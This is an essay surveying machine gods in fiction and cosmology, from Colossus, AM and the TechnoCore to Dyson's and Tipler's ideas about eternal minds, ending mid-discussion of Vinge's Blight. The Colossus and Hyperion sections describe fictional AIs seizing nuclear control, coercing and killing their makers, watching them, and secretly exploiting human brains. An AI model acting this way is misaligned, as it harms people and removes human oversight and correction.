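In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel that became a film in 1964, American bombers attack Moscow by mistake, and the president has New York destroyed as compensation to prevent a wider war. Tech Monitor (1997), a computer industry news service, paired the film with Paul Edwards's history *The Closed World* to remind readers that they owed their livelihoods to war. In Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday device goes off automatically after any nuclear attack, and nobody can disarm it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific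 adviser, explains that the device would not deter enemies if people could switch it off, because enemies might gamble that they would.

### Colossus

The American government in Jones's novel reasons in the same way. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the president announces that a computer now controls the country's nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it under the Rocky Mountains with its own power supply so that nobody, including him, can tamper with it. He left himself no way to get in and correct the machine because a saboteur could use it too. *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a University of Sydney film review, notes that he switches the computer on without beta testing, the usual trial run with outside users before a release.

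Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, unknown to American planners. Colossus asks to be connected to it, and the scientists agree. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic and before long are exchanging mathematics that no human knows. Colossus brings Guardian "up to speed", as a writer for the online magazine Strange Horizons puts it. According to the online essay *Colossus*, the film reached theaters a few months after computers at two Californian institutions made the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

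The two governments, worried about their secrets, cut the line. Colossus searches the world's communications networks for another route. Grauber, the director of the CIA, calls it a "persistent devil" and says "he" before correcting himself to "it". The president warns him not to personalize the machine, because "The next stop is deification." Colossus then threatens to retaliate unless it gets its connection back, and missiles fly in both directions. The governments give in, but too late to stop an American missile from destroying a Russian town, according to the synopsis on the Turner Classic Movies page *The Forbin Project*.

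Deterrence between governments works because each has cities to lose. Colossus lies under a mountain and has no population to protect, yet it can hit any city on Earth. Its makers can threaten nothing it values except the link to Guardian, and they have just seen how it responds when they interfere with that. They also can't assume it is bluffing, since it has already carried out one threat. Colossus now uses the arsenal that was supposed to protect the two countries from each other to deter them both.

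Forbin secretly meets Guardian's designer, Dr. Kuprin, to plan the destruction of both computers. According to *Overview — Colossus* (2019), a plot summary on Sci-fi Interfaces, a website about fictional technology, Russian agents then arrive by helicopter and kill Kuprin on the machines' orders. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant watch and has his staff build it movable cameras and a voice. Forbin claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress so that they can plot in private. When Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex, Forbin says every night. Colossus replies, "Not want. Require," and they settle on four.

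The conspirators try to overload the computer, and it has two technicians executed. The military tries to disarm the missiles one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus lets the work go on for a while, then detonates warheads in their silos in both countries.

Colossus does all this without malfunctioning. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls it an AI "of the old school", emotionless and arrogant, and contrasts it with HAL, the neurotic computer that breaks down in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Colossus does what its makers built it to do, which was to prevent war. They assumed they would stay in charge and saw no need to put that in its instructions. This is an unusual case of a machine taking its goal literally, because the makers do get what they asked for.

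In its closing broadcast, Colossus calls itself the voice of World Control. It offers mankind "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death" and promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It admits to killing thousands but argues that this will prevent millions of deaths. It says people will lose only their pride, and that obeying a machine hurts that pride less than obeying other humans.

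Suppose Colossus kills 10,000 people to prevent a war that would have killed 100 million. On average this saves lives if the chance of such a war was higher than 1 in 10,000, and few people in the 1960s would have put it lower. But this calculation omits the danger from Colossus itself, which keeps the peace by threatening to fire the same missiles. Because Colossus now controls them, people can no longer reduce the danger by disarming.

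Colossus also predicts that Forbin will come to regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers "Never!", and the film ends. The prediction isn't absurd. Colossus expects people to defend it out of self-interest once they have grown used to it and it has solved enough of their problems. They would then depend on it gladly, as people do on Asimov's Multivac, though Colossus would have gained that position by force.

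Jones tested the prediction in a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set about five years into the machine's reign. Wars have ended, and a religious body called the Sect worships Colossus as a god. Its members support Hipple's thesis that human groups tend to submit to overwhelming power, although Colossus has also given them the peace it promised. Even Forbin is now Colossus's chief human aide. A resistance movement, the Fellowship, brings Colossus down, but only with help from Martians, who turn out to have their own plans for Earth.

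### What AM wants

Ellison's story appeared in *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction* in March 1967 and won a Hugo Award. Its narrator, Ted, is one of five people who have lived inside a computer called AM for 109 years. Another, Gorrister, explains how this happened in a passage quoted on the study-guide website LitCharts. The Cold War turned into World War III, which became too complex for people to run, so China, Russia and the United States each built an underground computer to run it. They kept adding to these computers until the machines had honeycombed the planet. Then "one day AM woke up and knew who he was", linked itself up, and fed in "killing data" until only five people were left.

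In Andrews Henningfeld's summary, the computers become conscious because they link up, like the machine in "Answer". In Gorrister's account, AM wakes first and then makes the link itself, so people didn't make the fatal connection and couldn't have refused it. They could have stopped digging earlier, but no country could safely switch off its own AM during a war with the other two. Their names for the machine show how late they noticed the danger. AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then Adaptive Manipulator, and they called it the Aggressive Menace only after it woke.

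AM takes its name from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Harris-Fain, a critic whose essay the same study guide reprints, also hears in it God's words to Moses in Exodus, "I AM THAT I AM".

Many of AM's miracles also come from Exodus, where God uses them to free the Israelites and keep them alive, but AM uses them to torment its captives. It sends "hail, lava, boils or locusts" (quoted in a Kotaku Australia article on the story's video game version), and its manna tastes like boiled boar urine. God promises the Israelites a rescue from a burning bush. AM takes the same form to tell the starving group that they can eat if they kill a bird whose wings make hurricanes, and equips them with bows and arrows and a water pistol. After an earthquake swallows two of them, angels carry their mangled bodies back to the sound of "Go Down, Moses", circle a few times and drop them.

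AM describes its hatred in a speech that Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes. It says that its printed circuits run 387.44 million miles, long enough to reach the Sun and back twice, and that the word "hate" written on every "nanoangstrom" of them would not equal a billionth of what it feels. A nanoangstrom is thousands of times smaller than a proton, so nothing could be written on one, and AM chose the unit for its sound.

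Ted attributes AM's hatred to its situation. People gave it a mind but nothing to do with it: "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong." Ellison agreed in *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), where he compared AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it. He added that AM also hates because it has all the flaws of the people who programmed it, and they programmed it only for war.

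If the war programming is to blame, a computer built to run hospitals might have woken up friendly, but if the cause is having a powerful mind that can't go anywhere, any conscious machine could turn out like AM. Ted leans towards the second view and says all machines have an "innate loathing" of their makers. Harris-Fain finds it hard to imagine a toaster or a refrigerator feeling this way, and suspects that Ted is describing his own hatred of humanity.

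Ted is an unreliable witness. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, but he says so during an outburst about the other four plotting against him. Andrews Henningfeld suggests that all the events might take place in his head. Nothing in the text can disprove this, but it would leave the story without a machine, and Ellison doesn't seem to have intended it. He told Toperzer that anything Ted says may be a delusion, yet he also discussed the killings at the end as real events, and as "an act of great mercy".

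### What Ted's last act achieves

AM can heal the five, reshape their bodies, stop them from aging and enter their thoughts, but it can't leave the Earth or create life. Harris-Fain points out that Ellen, the only woman, has had no children in 109 years with four men, although AM would presumably enjoy having more people to torture. This is weak evidence, since AM may be keeping her barren, and the story's ending is more conclusive.

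The group walks to an ice cavern in search of canned food. They find the cans, but no can opener. Benny, mad with hunger, attacks Gorrister and starts eating his face. Ted realizes that Benny will fill his stomach and that Gorrister won't be allowed to die. AM has always prevented their suicides, but Ted has noticed that although they are immortal, they are "not indestructible". He kills both men with an ice spear. Ellen understands and kills Nimdok, the fourth man, and then Ted kills her. AM is enraged, but it can't bring them back.

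To avoid losing Ted as well, AM turns him into a "great soft jelly thing" that has no mouth and no way of harming itself. It also stretches his sense of time. Ted consoles himself that the other four "are safe at last", but a moment later he admits that AM has won.

Critics disagree about the killings. Harris-Fain sees Ted as both a human being at his worst and an emerging god, who damns himself to save the others. George Edgar Slusser couldn't tell whether Ted acts from "misguided love or disguised hate". The case for love is stronger, because Ellen joins in without being told. But nobody asks Benny, Gorrister or Nimdok whether they want to die, and Ted isn't sure that even Ellen did. He thinks her last expression might have been thanks, and then adds, "It's possible. Please."

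Whatever his motive, Ted is the only person in these stories who manages to deprive a machine of something it wants, though he can't stop AM. Ev dies before he can touch the switch, and all of Forbin's plots fail. Colossus can kill anyone who disobeys, and the threat works because people would rather live. AM has made life so terrible that its victims no longer fear death, so it can only threaten to keep them alive.

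Ellison kept to this idea when he helped turn the story into a video game in 1995, telling the developers from the start that he would make a game nobody could win. The game also covers why AM kept these five people in particular, which the story leaves open. According to Kotaku Australia, the designer David Sears raised this question, and he and Ellison answered it by writing longer life stories for the characters.

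### Captain Kirk and the false gods

The television series *Star Trek* (1966–1969) used the same kind of machine and usually got rid of it by the end of the episode. In "The Return of the Archons", broadcast in February 1967, a ruler named Landru has kept a planet calm for 6,000 years. His people believe he is present everywhere, and his robed Lawgivers "absorb" anyone who disobeys into a communal mind called the Body. Landru turns out to be a computer created by a long-dead leader of the same name, who had ended the planet's wars. Captain Kirk argues that its duty is to serve the good of the Body, that its rule is harming the Body, and that it must therefore remove the harm. The computer accepts this and destroys itself.

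In "The Apple", from October of that year, villagers bring food to a machine called Vaal. In return it controls the weather and keeps them healthy and young, but they have no children. Vaal kills intruders with lightning and nearly drags Kirk's ship, the *Enterprise*, out of orbit. Kirk stops the villagers from feeding it and has the ship fire on it until it fails. He tells them they are now free, which also means they will grow old. His science officer, Spock, is less sure this is an improvement and compares it to the expulsion from Eden.

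Both are false gods. Each has real power over its own planet, but it seems divine only to people who don't know what it is, and Kirk quickly finds out. He also comes from outside, with a warship. Nobody rescues Forbin or Ted, because Colossus and AM already control everything a rescuer could use.

Kirk's way of arguing wouldn't help the humans in these stories either. It works on Landru because the computer is breaking its own rule and cares that it is. Colossus isn't breaking any rule, since its task was to prevent war and it has done so. AM has outlived its purpose, so nobody can accuse it of failing. Ev has no chance to argue with the machine in "Answer".

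Ellison also wrote for *Star Trek*, and in 1968 he won Hugos for both the story of AM and his episode "The City on the Edge of Forever". In that episode, Kirk can save the future only by letting the woman he loves die, and no machine god threatens him.

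## Gods at the end of time: the Omega Point, Hyperion and Pantheon

Asimov's computer survives heat death by living in hyperspace, which exists only in fiction. Some physicists later asked whether a mind could outlast the stars without leaving the universe. In 1979 Freeman Dyson worked out how a mind might think forever as everything around it cooled. Frank Tipler instead proposed a universe that collapses and heats up, with a computer at its last moment that he identified with God. He called that moment the Omega Point, a name borrowed from a Jesuit priest. Dan Simmons built the priest's idea into his Hyperion novels, and the television series *Pantheon* tells a smaller version of the story, in which the god is the daughter of one of the characters.

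### A priest's theory of evolution

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit and paleontologist, believed that evolution was heading toward a final union with God, the Omega Point. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, explains the theory sympathetically and in modern terms. Matter forms increasingly complex things, from atoms to cells to animals, and Teilhard thought that consciousness rises with complexity. Once people cover the planet, radio, television and computers link them into a thinking layer that he called the noosphere. This layer keeps evolving until it reaches a critical point, leaves its material form and unites with God.

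The Church kept Teilhard from publishing these ideas. His main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out in French in 1955, after his death, and in English in 1959, three years after "The Last Question". Asimov probably came up with the idea of a merged mind independently of Teilhard.

Asimov's people lose their separate identities inside AC, while Teilhard insisted that people stay distinct and that God would be "all in everyone". Teilhard's Omega also exists before the world reaches it, and nobody builds it, so it isn't an emergent machine deity. Steinhart brings it closer to one by replacing Teilhard's vague "consciousness" with computing power.

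Teilhard knew that physicists expected the universe to run down. He listed this along with microbes, war and sterility as ways the world might end, but declared that none of them would cut evolution short, because its past record was so good. Every living species has survived so far, though, including those about to die out. Steinhart concedes that Teilhard's confidence was a matter of religious faith.

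### Thinking forever in the cold

Dyson, whose remark about God closes Vinge's essay on the Singularity, wanted a calculation. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, complained that the few physicists who had written about the end of the universe did so in an "apologetic or jocular style". His own argument starts from a guess that consciousness depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of. If so, life could leave flesh behind and move into something that suits the cold. He gave two examples, both from fiction: the thinking dust cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* and the artificial workers in Čapek's *R.U.R.*

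He then assumed a scaling law for life. If an engineer copied a creature with every energy in it halved, and put the copy in surroundings at half the absolute temperature, the copy would be alive and feel exactly as the original did, but would live at half speed. Each thought would use half as much energy and take twice as long, so the copy would need a quarter of the power. In general, power falls with the square of the temperature, while the rate of thinking falls only in proportion to it, so a society that keeps cooling gets more thoughts out of every joule.

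Waste heat spoils this simple plan. A body has to radiate away the heat from its thinking, and Dyson showed that the most it can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than its power use does. Below some temperature, it can't get rid of its heat. For a society as complex as humanity, with all the matter in Earth's living things to radiate from, his formula puts this limit at about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A society that can't cool below this limit has a fixed minimum rate of energy use, so it eventually runs out of energy.

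Dyson's solution was hibernation. A sleeping society does almost no thinking, but its radiators keep working, so it can catch up on cooling. Suppose the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both shrink as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking is proportional to the product of the two, so it shrinks as t^(−3/4). Power use is proportional to the waking fraction times the square of the temperature, so it shrinks as t^(−9/8). Over all future time, the society can therefore do an infinite amount of thinking with a finite amount of energy.

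When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, a society that started at 300 kelvin would be at about 9.5 kelvin and awake about 3 percent of the time. The number of its thoughts keeps growing forever, but only with the fourth root of time, so it doubles when the universe becomes 16 times as old. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

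A mind that lives forever also needs to store its memories, but a fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed number of digital bits. Dyson suggested analog storage, such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure to more digits as the stars moved apart. He acknowledged that he didn't know what would serve as a nerve or an eye at such temperatures, and that he had set aside the possibility that protons decay, which would leave no matter to build with.

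### Why acceleration defeats the plan

In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy, and its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out what such a constant would mean for Dyson's sleepers.

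A cosmological constant surrounds every observer with a horizon, about 18 billion light-years away by Krauss and Starkman's estimate, and nothing that happens beyond it can ever reach the observer. This limits the energy that a civilization can collect, but Dyson needed only a finite amount. The greater obstacle is a faint radiation that fills such a universe at a constant temperature of roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Nothing can cool below that temperature without a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the cooling saves. Each thought therefore needs a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Krauss and Starkman allow that creatures with a metabolism like ours could last more than 10⁵⁰ years, but not forever.

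They also argued that hibernation would fail even without acceleration. A sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. Their broader objection was that a finite amount of matter has a finite number of possible states, so a mind made from it must either erase old memories, which uses energy, or go on "reshuffling" the same data forever. Dyson answered that an analog mind would not have this limit. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a book on cosmology and the meaning of life, accepts his answer but notes that even with analog minds, his scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

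Krauss and Starkman suggested one way out, though they considered it far more speculative than the rest of their paper. A civilization might learn to make new "baby" universes and perhaps send information into them. AC does something similar, but only after everyone is gone.

### Tipler's collapsing universe

Dyson wrote that the thought of a closed universe gave him claustrophobia. In such a universe, space is finite, curves back on itself and, in the simple model he used, eventually collapses. As it shrank, the radiation filling it would grow hotter and fry everything. He calculated that life could not fit infinitely many thoughts into the time left unless it had infinite energy, and he considered the question settled. *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, by the science writer John Horgan, reports that Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, told Horgan that Dyson's paper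 had made him wonder about this case. Tipler presented his answer to a general audience in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

Tipler accepted that life would need infinite energy and thought the collapse would provide it. A shrinking universe gives up gravitational energy, as falling water does when it drives a mill, and nothing limits how much it can give up as its size approaches zero. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, adds that the total energy of a closed universe is always zero. Gravitational energy is negative, so as it falls towards minus infinity, the positive energy available to life has to rise towards infinity.

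With enough energy, thinking can speed up without limit. If a mind takes one second over its first thought, half a second over the second, a quarter over the third and so on, it completes infinitely many thoughts in two seconds. The universe would still end after a finite time as measured by a clock, but the mind inside would never reach its last thought. Tipler's computer lives forever in this way, whereas Dyson's sleepers do so by thinking more and more slowly.

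The collapse must also keep every part of the universe in contact until the end, or no single mind could survive. Most collapses would not do this, so life would have to nudge the universe to shrink unevenly, letting light travel all the way around it in one direction, then in another, infinitely often. To do so, life must already have spread across the whole universe and taken control of it. Everything then meets in a final point at which life's knowledge is infinite. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, an earlier article in a journal of religion and science, Tipler calls this a model for an "omnipresent, omniscient, omnipotent" God.

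In Tipler's theory, the computer can raise the dead because a person is a kind of program. Physics limits how much information can fit into a given space with a given energy. For a 70-kilogram person inside a sphere one meter in radius, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible people is therefore very large but finite, and a computer with unlimited memory could run all of them. Because it would simulate everyone who could have lived, it wouldn't need records to bring back a shepherd who died 5,000 years ago without leaving a trace.

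Besides the real shepherd, this method brings back all the people who never existed and countless versions of him with slightly different lives, and without records the computer can't tell which one is real. Some philosophers would also say that even a perfect copy is not the same person. And the computer has to want to help. Steinhart argues that an advanced civilization would simulate the dead out of ethical duty and a desire to know everything. But Ellison's AM would want such a computer too, so that it could bring back the four people Ted and Ellen killed and torture them again.

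Tipler went further and said that all this must happen. He and the cosmologist John Barrow had proposed the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise and, once it has, will never die out. Steinhart reports that Tipler defended the principle partly because it was beautiful, and finds this argument very weak. The theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg took the theory seriously, and in *Modern Cosmology* (1997) he named the principle as the theory's first and most important presupposition. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing Tipler's book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience".

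### Predictions and measurements

Tipler did at least make predictions that could prove him wrong. The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) describes the clearest one. Tipler predicted in his book that the Higgs boson, a particle that nobody had yet found, would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), give or take roughly 10 percent. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in 2012 at about 125 GeV, so he was off by more than four times the margin he allowed. He had stopped relying on the figure by 2007, and *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) gives only the range that experiments then permitted, from 114 to 251 GeV. His prediction for the top quark, another heavy particle, was close to its measured mass, but physicists already had a fair idea of that mass from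 other experiments.

Tipler's central prediction was that the universe is closed and will collapse. A reviewer for Science Musings (1994) pointed out that there was no convincing evidence for this. Later measurements found that space is very nearly flat, with curvature contributing well under 1 percent of the total energy density. The universe could still be very slightly closed, but its accelerating expansion is a bigger problem for Tipler's prediction, because with a cosmological constant even a closed universe can expand forever.

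Tipler admitted in 2007 that his theory would be false if the universe's expansion never stopped accelerating, and proposed that life would stop the acceleration. In his account, the acceleration exists because the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Future civilizations would turn ordinary matter entirely into energy to keep themselves alive, which would cancel the acceleration and start the collapse. But the matter has to disappear everywhere, even in regions nobody from Earth could ever reach. Tipler concluded that other intelligent species must live there, roughly one for every region as large as the part of the universe we can see, and that they would do the same.

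Nobody has observed the process he relies on, and the species he describes would all have to make the same choice without being able to communicate. The theory originally predicted the universe's future from physics, but it came to require people to bring that future about. It is now hard to refute by observation, because our descendants might still fix the problem.

### What newer results reopen

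Dark energy may not be constant. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that it has weakened over the last few billion years. The evidence fell short of what physicists require for a discovery, and its strength depended on which supernova data the team added. In November 2025 researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that astronomers had misjudged the brightness of supernovae from younger stars, and that the universe's expansion is already slowing. Most cosmologists still think it is speeding up. Another 2025 study, by the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues, fitted the DESI results with a model in which the universe starts to shrink in about 11 billion years and collapses about 9 billion years later.

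These results help Dyson more than Tipler. If dark energy fades to nothing, the universe no longer has a minimum temperature, which removes Krauss and Starkman's best argument against hibernation, though the alarm clocks needed to wake hibernating life would still break. Tipler needs dark energy either to turn negative or to fade in a closed universe, which would then collapse under its own gravity.

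Even then, his computer would first have to fill the universe. Space is so nearly flat that if it does curve back on itself, a trip around it at its present size would be more than a trillion light-years long. Light setting out today could cover only a small part of that in a universe with 20 billion years left. A discovery about dark energy also wouldn't change the mass of the Higgs boson.

### The TechnoCore's god

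Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) have both a machine god and a human one. In the far future, people live on many worlds joined by farcasters, doorways that lead instantly from one planet to another. The doors come from the TechnoCore, a society of AIs that broke away from human control centuries earlier. Nobody outside the Core understands how they work, but people use them anyway, and their government relies on the Core's predictions.

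The Core is trying to build an Ultimate Intelligence, a mind able to predict everything, but its members disagree about this. The Stables want to go on living alongside humanity, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care only about the new god, even if there is no place for them once it arrives. The AIs are in the same position as the people who built them. The title suits this, because John Keats's unfinished poem "Hyperion" is about old gods losing their place to younger ones. Simmons has the Core create a copy of Keats, an AI in a human body, who explains the factions to the detective Brawne Lamia.

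In the second novel, a second copy of Keats learns that the Core lives inside the farcaster network and gets some of its computing power from the brains of the people who pass through. Asimov's people knowingly give their minds to AC, one by one, at the end of very long lives, while Simmons's have their brains used without their knowledge during ordinary travel. The Core then attacks the human worlds, blames the Ousters, a people who live in deep space, and offers the government a weapon that would kill most of the people it is supposed to protect.

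Meina Gladstone, the head of the government, finds out and has the whole farcaster network destroyed. Unlike the people who depend on Multivac, she can switch off the machine that runs her civilization, and she does so knowing the harm it will cause. Planets that relied on food from elsewhere are cut off overnight, and a mob kills her. Her decision seems to have destroyed the Core as well, but in *Endymion*, set more than 250 years later, it has returned with a more attractive offer.

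This time the Core offers eternal life. A cross-shaped parasite called the cruciform attaches to the chest and rebuilds its host after death. The Catholic Church, which now rules most human worlds, gives it out as a sacrament, and the Core uses the wearers' brains just as it once used the travelers'. In the first novel, Father Paul Duré, a Jesuit who admires Teilhard, finds a tribe whose members have died and revived so many times that they have lost their sex and most of their intelligence. When a cruciform attaches to him, he nails himself to a tree that gives off lightning, and burns and revives there for years until the parasite lets go.

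Duré later becomes pope and takes the name Teilhard. Teilhard's idea also appears in the novels' other god, which, like his Omega Point, develops out of human consciousness. Ummon, one of the Core's AIs, says that this god has three parts, one of which, Empathy, fled into the past to avoid a war with the machine god. To draw Empathy out, the machine god sends back the Shrike, a metal creature covered in blades that impales people on a tree of thorns. The machine god expects that Empathy, a being made of compassion, won't be able to ignore their suffering. No other machine deity in these stories has a rival as powerful as itself.

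The last novel corrects some of what Ummon says. Its heroine, Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and the first Keats copy, traces the Core back to a real experiment of the early 1990s, in which the biologist Tom Ray let tiny programs copy themselves inside a computer and some evolved into parasites. She says the Core has lived off others ever since. She also teaches people to sense the memories and feelings of the living and the dead directly, without a parasite. The Church and the Core torture her to death, but people everywhere feel it happen, and many give up the cruciform. They defeat the Core by refusing what it offers, which people in "The Last Question" never think of doing.

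### Pantheon and the lonely god

The animated series *Pantheon* ran for two seasons, in 2022 and 2023. Craig Silverstein based it on short stories by Ken Liu, including "The Gods Will Not Be Chained". The series uses the initials UI, as Simmons does, but for "uploaded intelligence", a mind uploaded by a scan that destroys the brain.

In *Pantheon*, a teenager named Maddie Kim starts getting messages from her dead father, David, whose employer scanned his brain as he was dying and put the uploaded mind to work. Another company kidnaps an engineer named Chanda, scans him alive and makes his upload repeat the same working day with no memory of the one before. The companies treat these minds as property, and the uploads become dangerous when they escape. They can enter almost any network and think far faster than people, but a flaw in the uploading process wears them out, and the harder they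 think, the sooner they die. Dyson's sleepers survive by slowing down, and the early uploads could do the same if their enemies left them alone.

Once the flaw is fixed, many people choose to upload, but Maddie refuses. In the final episode, "Deep Time", she finally uploads, leaves Earth and spends more than 100,000 years becoming powerful enough to simulate entire worlds. She uses them to replay the history she came from, because the people she has lost are in it.

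| | AC in "The Last Question" | The Core's Ultimate Intelligence | Maddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grows from | A line of computers, and in the end all human minds | AIs that use human brains without asking | One person's upload |
| Who agreed to it | Everyone who merged | None of the people whose brains it uses | Maddie, but nobody in her worlds |
| What it wants | To answer a question | To defeat the human god | To see certain people again |
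| What it makes | A universe | A creature that causes pain | Copies of her own past |

AC absorbs everyone, so it has nobody left to miss. Maddie gains the powers of a god but remains one person, with a family, grudges and her original reasons for wanting those powers. She is also better placed than Tipler's computer to bring back the right people, because she remembers them. But a faithful copy of her world has to include its deaths. Her father must fall ill again in each copy, and if the people inside can feel, she is responsible for every one of those illnesses. Believers have long asked why a loving God allows suffering. Maddie allows it because she misses her father, and without it she would get back a different man.

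The finale also suggests that the world Maddie grew up in was itself a simulation. Something similar may happen in "The Last Question" if each universe produces the computer that makes the next. AC can't let go of its consciousness until it has its answer, but Maddie is free to stop. She turns down an invitation to the center of the galaxy to learn more, and enters one of her own worlds to live there as an ordinary girl.

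She doesn't escape heat death by doing this. A simulated world runs on energy from the world outside it, so all the nested worlds stop when the outermost one runs down. AC's universe is different because AC reverses entropy before it speaks.

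## Living beside superior minds: Vinge's Powers and Banks's Culture

The people in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and in the Culture novels (1987–2012) of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks live in galaxies that had gods long before they were born. Unlike Maddie Kim, who can stop being a god whenever she likes, these gods will not give up their power. Vinge's gods, called Powers, live at the edge of the galaxy and mostly ignore everyone else. Banks's, called Minds, run a society of trillions for the benefit of its members. Both writers had to explain why human beings would still matter there.

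### The story Vinge couldn't write

Vinge ran into this problem as a teenager. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls planning a story in 1962 about the first man to link his mind directly to a computer. His younger sister said it sounded dull except for the part about a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee. In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), an accidental connection gives an experimental chimp named Norman everything in the American government's files. Within six hours he escapes from the country's most secure base and uncovers a Soviet spy ring. The general wants to ban the technique and asks its inventor whom he would "give godhood to first". Then the general learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and realizes he will have to go ahead with it.

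Vinge never wrote the sequel about a human with Norman's powers. When he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought "Bookworm, Run!" for *Analog*, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

The blog post *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), on the site Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's rule silly because his magazine had described space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed. But a writer can describe a rocket from the outside, while the thoughts a writer gives a superhuman character can't be better than the writer's own best. An author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, which makes the character seem quick. Vinge's 1993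 essay on the Singularity calls a mind that is merely quick "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that speed alone would amount to much. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never have a single human insight.

According to his own list of essays, Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. He predicted that once people had made intelligences greater than their own, humans would no longer play the leading part in events. By 1993 he thought that writers of realistic science fiction had noticed this before anyone else, because they felt "an opaque wall" across the future. Earlier writers had put the unknowable millions of years ahead and filled the time before it with galactic empires. But if the Singularity was only decades away, even an empire of a few planets would come after it, and no human being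 would be in charge.

### Zones of Thought

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) gets around the wall by changing the laws of physics. In the novel, how well a mind can work depends on its distance from the center of the galaxy. The Unthinking Depths surround the center, and almost no intelligence is possible there. The Slow Zone, which contains Earth, comes next. People can think there, but computers can't become conscious and nothing can travel faster than light. Conscious computers and faster-than-light travel become possible in the Beyond, and get easier farther out. The Transcend is at the rim, and minds there can grow into Powers.

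Machines get stupider as they move inward, and so do people, though more slowly. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, once sailed toward the Depths with a fleet looking for advanced civilizations. He remembers "staggering around at about IQ 60" and fiddling with the life support, which probably killed him. Thousands of years later, traders find the wreck and revive him in the Beyond.

*A Finite Future* (2011), an article on the publisher Tor's website, calls the Singularity "completely kooky" but credits it with leading Vinge to invent the Zones. Vinge believed in it so firmly that he had to find a reason why it hadn't happened to his characters, and the article compares this to a strict verse form pushing a poet toward a good line. In an introduction to the novel, the critic John Clute (2020) traces the Zones to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out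 of a region of space that has been making everyone stupid. He thinks Vinge was the only space-opera writer of the time to design a galaxy truly fit for stories.

The Zones keep humans relevant to the plot by limiting where superhuman minds can exist. Nobody in the novel knows whether the Zones are natural or some older mind made them, and Vinge never suggested that real space works this way. He expected superhuman machines to appear on Earth, with no Slow Zone to protect people from them.

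### Applied theology

People in the Beyond trade with the Powers, fear them and study them. They call this study applied theology. Its scholars can't follow a Power's reasoning, but they have archives going back millions of years that record what happened to races that dealt with Powers. Some Powers are playful and some are malevolent, but few bother to destroy other races, a task the novel compares to "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". A Power that does turn on the rest of the galaxy is called a Perversion.

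People may never know more about superior minds than how to predict some of what they do, though that might be quite a lot. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection of replies to Vinge's essay, one contributor grants that people might be as ants to the new intelligences but points out that ants can predict some of what humans do. However, ants rely on long experience, and their predictions tend to fail when people do something new, such as inventing insecticide.

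Vinge mostly follows Campbell's rule by showing the Powers through what they do to others. The most important of these is Pham, whom a Power called Old One has rebuilt as its agent. Before it dies, Old One loads part of itself into Pham's head. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge explains that this made Pham a "direct witness" to the nature of the Powers.

Vinge breaks the rule in the prologue, which shows a Perversion's own thoughts. The passage opens with the words "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails", and it describes the creature's feelings with "Try emotions", followed by a list of human ones. In his working notes, which he later published with the novel, Vinge complained beside this passage, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV" (the Blight is the Perversion, and PoV means point of view).

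### How careful people release the Blight

The researchers who create the Blight take safety seriously. They come from Straumli Realm, a human civilization in the upper Beyond, and have found an archive just inside the Transcend that has lain buried for about five billion years. They bring their families and their own computers, and set up their laboratory far from any inhabited world. They plan to stay a year or five and learn "a secret or two" that will make their people rich.

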